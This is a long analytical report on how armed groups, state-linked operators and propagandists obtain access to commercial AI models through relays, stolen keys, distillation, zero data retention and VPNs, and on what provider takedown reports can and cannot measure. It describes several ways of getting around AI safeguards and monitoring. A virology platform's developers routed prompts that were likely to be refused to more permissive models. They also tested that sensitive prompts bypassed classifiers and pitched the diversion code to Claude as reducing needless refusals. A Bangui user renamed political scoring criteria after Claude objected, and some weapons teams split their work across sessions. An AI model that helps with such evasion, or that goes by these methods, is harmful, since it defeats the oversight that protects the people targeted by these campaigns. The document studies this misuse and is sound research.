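Zhang and colleagues studied the market from the buyers' side and found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Eleven used ready-made open-source software that manages keys and redistributes access, so setting up a relay doesn't take much skill.

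In the conference papers where the researchers began their search, 21 of 92 projects that called a language model's API had used at least one relay. Most people who wrote the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. The papers show that many relay customers only want a model they can't easily buy, though a sample of academic papers cannot show who else buys from relays. A provider that treated every relay customer as a suspected fighter would wrongly suspect many graduate students.

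#### More than a dozen customers in one account

Anthropic found one relay account through a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Someone had created it with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and connected through US servers that hid their location. The operator's logins led to proxies also used by a banned group of accounts.

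One customer drafted an entire application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and doses. The classifiers allowed the work because it focused on weakening a virus. The account data described only the relay, but the text showed that the application came from a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities, which gave Anthropic a fairly good idea of who was asking and why.

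The relay would have hidden a less talkative customer much better. An unusual mixture of subjects normally helps identify an armed group's account, but a relay produces such a mixture by combining unrelated customers. One might ask about motorcycle repairs, another about military radios and a third about gunshot wounds. A monitor that summarised the whole account could easily flag these three innocent people as one insurgent. To avoid that, the provider first has to work out that the account is a relay and then separate the customers by language, writing style or project.

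A relay can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts, creating the same problem of unlinkable accounts that Sun and colleagues studied. The provider may still be able to see a whole conversation, because software that uses a chat API normally resends the earlier messages with each new one. The last request can therefore contain the full conversation even if every message went through a different account. It is harder for the provider to link separate conversations to the same customer.

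#### The relay may keep the text, or use another model

Customers who use a relay to hide from a provider expose their text to the relay's operator. Anthropic reports that some operators save these exchanges and sell them to AI companies as training data. It says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that another, MiniMax, ran its own relay through a shell company that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A fighter's questions could end up in a Chinese company's training data without the company recognizing them.

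Sometimes the request never reaches the advertised model. When Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the relays, 11 failed a check that compares a model's answers with the characteristic answers of known models. The check is probabilistic, so it doesn't prove which model answered. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent correctly through the official API, but only about 37 per cent through the relays. If a relay sold "Gemini" and ran a cheaper model instead, Google would have no record of the conversation.

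Former ISWAP members described getting subscriptions from contacts abroad, not using relays. The better evidence on criminal use concerns hackers. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on attackers who use software that lets AI agents carry out much of a hacking operation. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the availability of this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

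That phrase covers two routes that differ greatly in what a provider can detect. If the attacker buys resold access to Claude, Anthropic still receives every request and can run its classifiers on it, but no provider receives anything if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine. The passages Martin quotes do not give the number of attackers who used each route.

### Stolen API keys

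Criminals search for API keys on a large scale. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

A key can be stolen from a company other than the one that owns it. In the criminal case where attackers used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, they had taken one target's AI keys from its software vendors. Even if the target had protected its own computers perfectly, hackers could still have worked under its name.

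Providers can ask the owner of a stolen key about suspicious use, which they can't do with a shared phone. Suppose a bakery chain in Lyon uses its key to sort invoices, and one night someone uses the key to ask for help breaking into a retailer. The change in subject, hours and network address would be obvious, and a phone call could settle the matter. The misuse would be much harder to notice if the key belonged to a general-purpose chatbot whose thousands of users already asked about all kinds of subjects. If an armed group used such a key for a few dozen questions a week, the owner might not even notice the difference in the bill.

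### Customers who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek

Anthropic alleges that two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, acted as intermediaries by silently sending some customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. They also kept exchanges to train their models, a practice called distillation. A third company, Xiaomi, saved its customers' conversations and put them through Claude later, so those customers never saw Claude's answers.

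| Company | What Anthropic says it did with customers' requests | Volume Anthropic attributes to it | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Forwarded them and showed customers the answers | Almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days; over 23 million exchanges of all kinds from May to July 2026 | 5,380 for the forwarded requests |
| DeepSeek | Forwarded those of selected users of coding tools | Over 12.1 million exchanges of all kinds in 14 days of July 2026 | Not stated |
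| Xiaomi | Saved them and replayed them later | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days of March and April 2026 | More than 1,500 |

The larger totals include other material that the companies extracted for training, so they are not a count of forwarded customers. They are still far above the figures from February, when Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million requests to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic getting better at recognising the traffic.

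Moonshot's forwarded requests averaged about 56 per account over the ten days, or fewer than six a day, which looks like an ordinary person using a chatbot. Most of the accounts also appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic does business. A campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. A limit on messages per account might catch the Alibaba campaign but would miss Moonshot's requests.

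To find accounts like these, Anthropic looks for irregularities in their metadata. It then tries to attribute the whole group to an organisation before acting, rather than banning accounts one at a time. But one group of accounts may serve several organisations. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

#### What the forwarded text gave away

Anthropic had no account data for Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers but still learned details about some of them. One person uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in the Chinese city of Chengdu and asked whether a specific person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic judged that this user probably had links to the Chinese military. An engineer at a large state-owned company exposed working passwords and internal code from several Chinese firms.

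DeepSeek also forwarded requests from an IT operator who was handling data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The requests contained working credentials for a government database. The operator presumably thought the data was going to a Chinese company, but it reached an American one through an account with no mention of Russia.

The operator's files revealed more about his employer than a network address would have. His purpose is less clear from them, since maintaining a database is routine work in any ministry, and Anthropic does not accuse him of building a weapon. Forwarded text mainly exposes people who upload their work, who tend to be engineers and officials rather than fighters asking about vehicle repairs.

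Anthropic could do little about an individual it found this way. It could block the account used for the request, but DeepSeek could send the next request through another account or answer it with its own model, and the operator might never notice.

The forwarding that Anthropic describes does not show that Boko Haram's questions to DeepSeek also went to Claude. It took place in 2026 and involved people who reached DeepSeek through coding tools, while the former fighters described a chatbot and were mostly recalling 2023 and 2024.

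#### Have the companies answered?

Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its own models, and that he objected to distillation done without permission.

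The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of an investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot by China's internet regulator. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had questioned staff at both companies and had not decided on a penalty by 22 September. Stan also writes that all seven Chinese companies in Anthropic's report relayed customers' requests, but Anthropic alleges live forwarding only by Moonshot and DeepSeek.

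The regulator investigating the forwarding could confirm it, because it can demand the companies' routing records, but it has not published any findings. Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind its figures. There was already a dispute over evidence in July, when researchers objected that US officials had shown no proof that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report is probably right about the main point, because it is far more specific than a general accusation, with dates, account counts and descriptions of individual customers.

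An independent test would be difficult because DeepSeek allegedly forwarded only selected users' requests. Researchers could send questions to Kimi or DeepSeek and check whether the answers resembled Claude's, much as Zhang and colleagues did with relays, but if DeepSeek hadn't selected them, the questions they sent it wouldn't reach Claude.

### What zero data retention removes

Businesses have good reasons to ask a provider not to keep their text. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality, and a hospital may break the law by letting another company store patients' records. A court also cannot make a provider hand over text it didn't keep.

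Zero data retention limits a provider's ability to search past requests when new evidence appears. Suppose soldiers near Lake Chad capture a laptop in June and find that its owner used a particular translation app. If the provider keeps that app's traffic for 30 days, it can search May's requests for place names found on the laptop. Under zero data retention, it can search only the text its classifiers flagged at the time, and it can't run a new classifier on the rest.

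Refusals and real-time classifiers still work because neither needs a stored record. Since API software resends the earlier messages, a classifier can judge the conversation so far, not only the latest message. The provider can also store classifier scores without storing the messages themselves. If an account produced 200 borderline scores in a week when similar customers produced three, the provider would know that the account was unusual but not why.

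The operators of the platform for virologists that Anthropic found in May 2026 both sent their traffic through US infrastructure to get around Anthropic's country restrictions and used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content. They also built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude was likely to refuse.

For their own work, the platform's developers used Claude outside the zero-data-retention channel, through resellers and accounts with invented identities. Anthropic reports that in those sessions they referred to academic researchers as customers who disliked being blocked by its classifiers. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models, because the developers presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Anthropic could study the platform's design from these sessions, even though it could not see most of the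 users' conversations.

The diversion also weakens classifiers, the one check that works without storage. A classifier can flag only what it receives, and the developers tested their software to make sure that the most sensitive prompts went elsewhere. The better the software worked, the less suspicious the platform's remaining traffic would have looked to Anthropic. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

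Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention. That condition is reasonable for a few thousand virologists but harder to justify for every business with an API key, because law firms and hospitals would lose valuable privacy so that the provider could look for a very small number of dangerous customers.

### Chats that the operator cannot read

Under zero data retention, the provider's computers still handle readable text. Some consumer services try to make the text unreadable even to the company that runs them. Meta announced one such system, Private Processing, for its messaging service WhatsApp in 2025. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, which is a problem if a user wants an AI model to summarise unread messages.

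With Private Processing, the user's phone checks that the server is running software whose fingerprint Meta has published. It then encrypts the messages so that only a sealed part of the server's hardware, called a trusted execution environment, can decrypt them. The model runs inside that environment, and the system does not keep the messages afterwards. Another company's relay forwards the request, so Meta doesn't see the phone's network address. An anonymous credential proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.

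If this works as designed, Meta cannot tell what someone asked, who asked it or what it was for. The model can still refuse, and Meta could run a classifier inside the sealed environment to block a reply. But if the classifier sent flagged messages to Meta's staff, it would break the promise of privacy that makes the system attractive. Meta also couldn't easily ban the user, because it wouldn't know whose account to close. If a commander had 80 messages from his fighters summarised, Meta couldn't distinguish that from a parents' group summarising its chat.

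Meta designed Private Processing to help users with their own messages, for example by summarizing them or suggesting wording. When Meta announced it, ordinary chats with the Meta AI assistant did not use it, and Meta could read those chats. Meta AI was one of the six chatbots that former Boko Haram members named.

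## What have published takedown reports found in conflict zones?

A takedown report is a provider's public description of misuse it found and the accounts it banned. The most detailed one on armed conflict is Anthropic's report of September 2026. It includes six cases of work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. OpenAI's reports contain more about propaganda, including several campaigns about the war in Ukraine and Russia's role in Africa.

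### Missile engineers in northern Yemen

The case in Anthropic's report that comes closest to an armed group's weapons programme is from Yemen, where a small team in the north was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles with several variants. Anthropic does not name any group, but the obvious candidate for the team's employer is the Houthi movement, an armed group that took Sanaa in 2014, controls much of the north and has fired missiles at Israel.

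The team already had hardware and knew how to work with it. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a missile in flight. The members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Yemen. It reports that the users in its weapons development cases got around its access controls, but it doesn't explain how this team did. The members hid the software's purpose and divided the work between sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the team's requests. Anthropic found them through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work.

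The team test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours members returned to Claude for help working out what had gone wrong. Anthropic presumably learned of the launch from those questions. The team would have had less reason to mention a successful test, so a provider that follows a weapons programme through requests for help will tend to learn more about its failures than its successes.

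Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only part of the programme, and it has no evidence that the team deployed a working weapon. It banned the accounts and passed information to governments and companies. However, the team had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude or commercial engineering software, so it can keep testing designs.

A consultant built a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic interrupted the design work by banning the consultant, but the agency kept the platform, which runs on local computers with AI models installed on them.

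### Freelancers, a buyer and a naval handbook

The Russians who worked on a drone swarm were probably a small freelance team that took civilian and military jobs. Anthropic found ties to a regional university but does not think the team was part of the Russian state. The members claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence and two state-backed technology programmes. Anthropic could not verify this, and freelancers have a reason to exaggerate such connections.

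They wanted software that would let small attack drones coordinate with one another, find targets and strike without a person approving each attack. A small language model on board would choose whether to attack, observe or return. If the drones ever flew, Anthropic would have no record of those choices.

The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and started the weapons project in mid-May. The accounts were at least several months old by then, so a check for suspicious new accounts would probably have missed them. Eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work, and a reviewer who opened one of those would have seen only routine programming.

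The ninth account left little doubt about the project's purpose. The team trained its target-recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted what the footage showed into "enemy" and "friendly", and listed Russian equipment as friendly. Its demonstrations repeatedly used the same target in Donetsk. The team had also gone beyond simulation by loading some of the code onto real circuit boards. Claude Code saved its work directly in the team's project files, which a ban does not delete.

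Purpose was harder to establish for the Russian buyer who claimed that one purchase was for biomedical research. This user, who identified as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, was looking for German magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers made for spacecraft, oxygen equipment for aircrews, and encryption systems. The user also won a contract to build a hospital, which the laws of war protect, for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

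The buyer used a VPN to get around Anthropic's country restrictions, and used Claude to look up prices for about 40 items per tender and to write to suppliers in English, Chinese and Russian. In the emails, the buyer claimed to work in foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation, but asked for delivery to Russia. The buyer also had Claude explain how existing importers moved such goods through China and Hong Kong, with the costs at each step. For some orders, Anthropic could not confirm that the final customer belonged to the government or the defence industry. The buyer described one order as already shipped, and an AI provider can rarely get stronger evidence of a delivery than a statement like this.

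In another case, a user linked to Iran used only public sources to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces. The sources included ship and aircraft transponder codes, commercial satellite images, and the captions of military photographs, from which the user made a list of American personnel. Amateur ship-spotters use some of the same material, but they do not usually produce targeting recommendations or research security flaws in shipboard equipment, as this user did.

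The user also worked on software for Iranian state systems through the account, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. This work was further evidence of who the user was working for. Anthropic banned the account and informed government authorities. The company does not date the handbooks or say whether anybody used them in an attack, so it is unclear how they relate to the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026.

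### Spying on Ukraine and on fighters in Syria

A provider may see a missile's software but not its launch. Anthropic could see much more of the harm in the Russian espionage campaign against Ukraine, because Claude carried out parts of the attacks. Claude ran commands on victims' computers, collected passwords and helped to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operators stepped in mostly to adjust the automated workflows.

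They scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. They also copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. To reach some targets, they broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi and looked for guests such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

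Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments connect with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft published a report on the hotel technique in July 2026. Microsoft makes the Windows and email software that the hackers attacked, so it probably had evidence from the victims' side that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic does not say whether Microsoft's work helped it find the accounts.

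In Syria, a user working in Chinese targeted Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army and whose units China designates as terrorists. The user, whose aims matched those of China's state security services, tried to recruit informants close to the fighters and offered money for information about their units. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

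Anthropic's records of this operation therefore include the words of people in Syria who may never have used Claude. The operator also collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups by other means and gave them to Claude to analyse. Anthropic assesses with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for state security. Claude refused several of the most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation, but it helped with enough of the work for a recruitment effort to run for several days.

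### Propaganda about wars and African politics

An AI provider can sometimes notice a propaganda campaign before a social network does, because the people running the campaign use the model to plan it and write the material. Once the campaign goes live, the social network is better placed to observe it. Anthropic says it cannot observe a campaign after that point and relies on outside research and other companies' data to find out what happened next.

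#### A radio station in Bangui

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used one Claude account to help run the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Wagner's former influence branch, which Russian foreign intelligence is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

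Claude turned pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts. It also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It scored journalists' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

The user asked Claude to name real people as militants in order to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In a country with active armed groups, an accusation like that could get someone killed. Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, who also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Most of the text looked like an ordinary local journalist's work, so Anthropic might not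 have found the account without the tip.

#### Russian campaigns that OpenAI found

OpenAI has found several Russian campaigns about Africa. One of them, which it calls Stop News, lost its accounts in 2024, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes its return. The operators produced French articles that praised Russia's role in Africa, English articles that criticised Ukraine, and advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. The advertisements suggest that the operators were a marketing company with several kinds of client.

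The operators also wrote video scripts with ChatGPT and made the videos with other companies' tools, which OpenAI could not identify. Few people seem to have noticed the results, and the campaign's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025. In 2024 OpenAI had judged the campaign's reach partly by its apparent partnerships with British websites. But the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their content to those sites without the owners' knowledge.

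OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers two more campaigns. OpenAI began investigating the first, "No Bell", after a lead from Meta. A single user, probably in Russia, wrote articles about African politics that appeared on real African news sites, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with Godsin's byline but no credible evidence that he existed. The user received instructions in Russian from a manager, whom OpenAI does not identify. The user also asked ChatGPT to modify an image that seemed to come from Gemini, so Google may also have had records of the user's activity.

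The second campaign involved Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. People linked to Rybar used ChatGPT to write posts for its own channels and comments for accounts with no declared connection to it. OpenAI traced six posts in a batch of seven to six different X accounts. Views per post ranged from 57 to more than 150,000. Since the same prompt had produced all the posts, the difference probably came from the accounts' follower counts, which ranged from 827 to more than 600,000.

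One Rybar user also worked on proposals for Africa, including an election interference team with local agents, an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a plan for Madagascar that raised the idea of inflaming street protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals. The proposals may have been sales pitches that nobody bought, but a provider would also have trouble detecting a network of agents paid in cash.

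In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts of a Russian operation in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The operators controlled a supposed research centre whose local employees apparently did genuine research without knowing they worked for Russians.

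Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators connected through VPNs and mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content. It still rated the operation in Category 5 of a six-category scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest level it had disrupted. The operators took care to hide a front organisation, but the reports they wrote with ChatGPT described the operation. Such reports need some caution, since employees may exaggerate their successes to a superior.

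#### Clients and false witnesses

A provider can identify the company that ran a campaign and still not know who that company's customer was. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, which carried at least 8,913 articles, to a French advertising agency with a single Claude account. The sites published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically favoured its government in the conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more of the agency's customers had a stake in that conflict, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

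Anthropic had high confidence that the user behind a campaign about Sudan was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, partly because a file of standing instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients. The user ran about 300 fake social media accounts, compiled dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan, and wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council in the name of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. Anthropic states in its overview of its influence cases that someone delivered ghost-written testimony at a live session of the council, but in its account of this case it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

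Disguising a connection may do little to hide users who reveal where they are and who they work for. The users of three accounts connected with Iranian propaganda bodies registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, but then repeatedly told Claude their location, employer and job. In a campaign about the 2026 war, they attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND and Brookings.

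### The search for jihadist accounts

In its chapters on hacking, influence operations, surveillance and conventional weapons, Anthropic ties no account to Boko Haram, Islamic State, al-Qaeda or their affiliates. The case studies listed in OpenAI's October 2025 and February 2026 reports do not include such an account either, and its June 2026 report covers only two Chinese campaigns.

A provider may still have published such a case elsewhere. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, most of them in earlier reports, and four other companies made or ran the chatbots that former Boko Haram members named. But the absence is striking given Juelich's interviews, in which former members described years of use on several platforms.

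If the interviewees are right, providers blocked some of the group's accounts. A provider could have closed an account over questions about explosives without learning that the user was in a camp near Lake Chad, in which case it would have had no jihadist case to publish. It could also have identified the user and withheld the case to protect a police or intelligence investigation.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. Foreign trainers began visiting ISWAP's camps in 2023, but OpenAI did not start publishing threat reports until February 2024. Anthropic's September report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025, by which time most of the events the interviewees described were at least a year old.

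Two of the users or groups in Anthropic's report had links to organisations that have fought wars, but both were producing propaganda. One was the user in Bangui linked to Wagner. The other was a group that Anthropic connects with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement that once had its own army. At least four people in the group worked for media outlets of the movement's political front. The group used Claude to imitate a real activist on Telegram and talk to his contacts, including people inside Iran.

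### Who gets caught

The table compares twelve of the cases, the first nine from Anthropic and the last three from OpenAI. "Not stated" means the provider's account of the case does not explain the point.

| Who, and what they wanted | Access | How the provider found them | What it could not see or confirm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in Yemen; missile software (GTG-87001) | Claude not offered there; method not stated | Internal weapons investigation | Most of the wider programme | Banned; kept an offline toolkit |
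| Russian freelancers; drone swarm (GTG-27005) | Nine accounts through rented servers | Internal weapons investigation | Whether the state funding was real | Banned; code already in their own files |
| Russian buyer; goods for military customers (GTG-27006) | VPN | Not stated | Some of the final customers | Banned; monitoring for new accounts |
| Iran-linked user; naval targeting (GTG-30005) | One account; method not stated | Not stated | Any use of the handbooks | Banned; authorities informed |
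| Russian spies; Ukrainian secrets (GTG-20006) | Not stated | Not stated | Less than usual, since Claude ran parts of the attacks | Disrupted; intelligence shared |
| China-linked recruiter; informants in Syria (GTG-14010) | Not stated | Not stated | The operator's exact employer | Banned; monitoring for a return |
| Russian speaker in Bangui; radio propaganda (GTG-04001) | One account; method not stated | Tip from researchers | Planning done before the user turned to Claude | Banned |
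| French agency; fake news sites (GTG-54002) | One account; method not stated | Regional influence investigation | The paying customers | Banned |
| UAE-linked user; Sudan and the UN (GTG-84002) | One account; method not stated | Internal investigation | Whether the material reached its audience | Banned |
| Stop News; Russia's image in Africa | Not stated | Not stated; OpenAI knew the operation from 2024 | Which tools made the videos | Banned again |
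| No Bell; articles on African politics | One account; method not stated | Lead from Meta | The manager's identity | Banned; Meta removed Facebook pages |
| Rybar; posts, and plans for Africa | Not stated | Not stated | How the comments reached other accounts | Banned |

Most of the people in these cases were doing skilled office or technical work, and most used the model for long projects. They wrote software, filled in tenders, managed staff or produced articles by the thousand. No case centres on a fighter asking a few short questions about a motorcycle, a wound or an ambush.

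Readers cannot tell from these cases how common such questions are, because a short question gives a provider no evidence comparable to the drone team's combat footage or the Bangui station's contracts.

What a user is working on also seems to affect how a provider finds the misuse. Anthropic found the missile and drone teams by looking for weapons development, which involves unusual code. The user in Bangui and whoever wrote the Godsin articles mostly produced text that could have come from a journalist, and both investigations started with outsiders who had seen the published results. Two cases of each kind are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. An insurgent's questions about vehicles or tactics are more like the journalistic text than the weapons code, and nobody publishes the answers where a researcher or a social network could notice them.

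ISWAP's AI units included engineers and bomb-makers, which made them more like the team in Yemen than like a lone fighter with a phone. If a provider does publish a jihadist weapons case, it will probably involve a unit like these.

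## How well do takedown reports measure the misuse that occurs?

Takedown reports alone can't show whether the lack of a published jihadist case means that few such accounts existed, that providers missed them, or that providers found them and didn't disclose them. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has identified, not as typical misuse.

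One provider can detect five times as much misuse as another and still publish the same number of cases. In a hypothetical example, the same number of armed groups' AI units use each of two providers' models. The first provider detects half of the units, identifies 40 per cent of those as belonging to an armed group, and publishes one in five of the cases it identifies. It therefore publishes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, which is one case for every 25 units. The second detects only one unit in ten and identifies the same share of those, but it publishes every case it identifies, so it also publishes 4 per cent.

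### How companies choose their cases

Anthropic investigated "multiple" weapons projects over the past year and describes six in detail, but doesn't state how many it left out. Its 30-day sweep of activity linked to state institutions comes closest to a proper count because it covers a defined period and set of users. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many of the research efforts it identified in the sweep were worrying.

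A company may also publish a case because of its subject. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy, one connected to a network of fake accounts that attacked OpenAI. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of its six categories of spread, but explained that it considered the choice of target important, which is a fair reason to publish. However, anyone who used the report to estimate what Chinese propagandists usually write about would overestimate how much they focus on data centres.

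Takedown reports are much better at establishing that a kind of misuse happens than how often it happens. A provider would probably leave out a fighter's question about a motorcycle clutch, even if it knew who had asked, because the question is neither notable nor novel. One well-documented case is enough to show that missile engineers in Yemen could get help from Claude, but it reveals almost nothing about how many others did.

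Companies also lack a common unit for counting. The Russian drone team that Anthropic reported had nine accounts and appears as one case, while a single reseller account served more than a dozen customers. Even the figures within one case can be hard to compare. Anthropic says the Russian spies targeted "more than 20" organisations worldwide, but also that they scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. Both figures can be correct, but it is unclear what Anthropic counts as a target.

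Takedown reports also lag behind the misuse they describe. Anthropic disrupted some of the activity in its September report about nine months before publishing it. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may explain that, but Fable 5 came out only in June, and the report covers disruptions up to August. An investigation that takes several months would hardly have had time to find misuse of it.

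### 11.4 million banned accounts

Statistics on banned accounts include every ban, so they avoid the problem of choosing cases. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In February 2025 it had reported 1.1 million bans for the previous six months, and in August 2025 it reported 690,000 for the six months after that.

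The more than sixteenfold rise in bans in a year doesn't show that misuse grew as much, because Anthropic has more users than it did and resellers open accounts by the thousand. The company may also be counting more kinds of ban. The 2025 pages mention only violations of its usage policy, while the 2026 page adds violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. A student in Sanaa who used a VPN to get help with an essay could now be counted in the same total as the missile engineers.

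Users appealed against 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 of them, or about 11 per cent. In the second half of 2024 it overturned about 4 per cent of appealed bans. These figures do not measure how often bans are mistaken, because not everyone who is banned appeals. A reseller with a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an aid worker who has lost her account may not know how.

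Anthropic gives much more detail about child safety. In the same six months, it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. The same page has no such breakdown for terrorism or weapons. It would be useful to know how many accounts the company banned on those grounds and how it found them.

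### Who publishes what

Case reports, ban totals and figures on government requests measure quite different things.

| Company | Case reports | Banned accounts | Government requests for user data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since February 2024; several in 2026 | No total on its transparency page | 794 in January–June 2026 |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025; September 2026 | 11.4 million in January–June 2026 | Reports every six months |
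| Google | Four on AI threats in 2026 | Some case reports mention disabled accounts | Company-wide totals |

OpenAI's most recent case report is *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October. Google's reports draw on different sources from the other two companies' reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, uses activity in Gemini, Google's research and the work of Mandiant, Google's security business, which helps organisations after a break-in. The November edition also covers the misuse of other companies' tools. A case in a Google report may therefore have left no record in Gemini.

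Microsoft and Meta also publish threat reports, based on what they find across their wider businesses. Microsoft's July 2026 report on hotel wifi attacks is one example. The table does not cover Grok, Meta AI or DeepSeek, three of the six chatbots that former Boko Haram members named. It also does not cover models from Mistral, Moonshot or Alibaba, though those companies may publish material elsewhere.

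Government requests for user data mostly reflect what the police are interested in. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account data without conversations, 146 for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 224, 75 and 10, and disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the 10 emergency requests. These totals don't show whether any of the requests concerned armed groups in conflict zones.

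National security requests are even harder to interpret because Anthropic reports them a year late and only in a range. For 2024 it reported between 0 and 99 requests, concerning between 0 and 99 accounts, so a reader can't tell whether it received any.

AI companies also publish figures under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of its service that fall under the act, and OpenAI's report for 2025 covers activity in the EU. Neither report would help anyone count misuse in Nigeria or Yemen.

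### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the parts of a case that left traces on the public internet. For the dating-app fraud, Anthropic lists web domains, a network address and app names, which any security researcher can look up. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on a supposed research institute's website were copies of other people's work. Anyone with a search engine could repeat that check.

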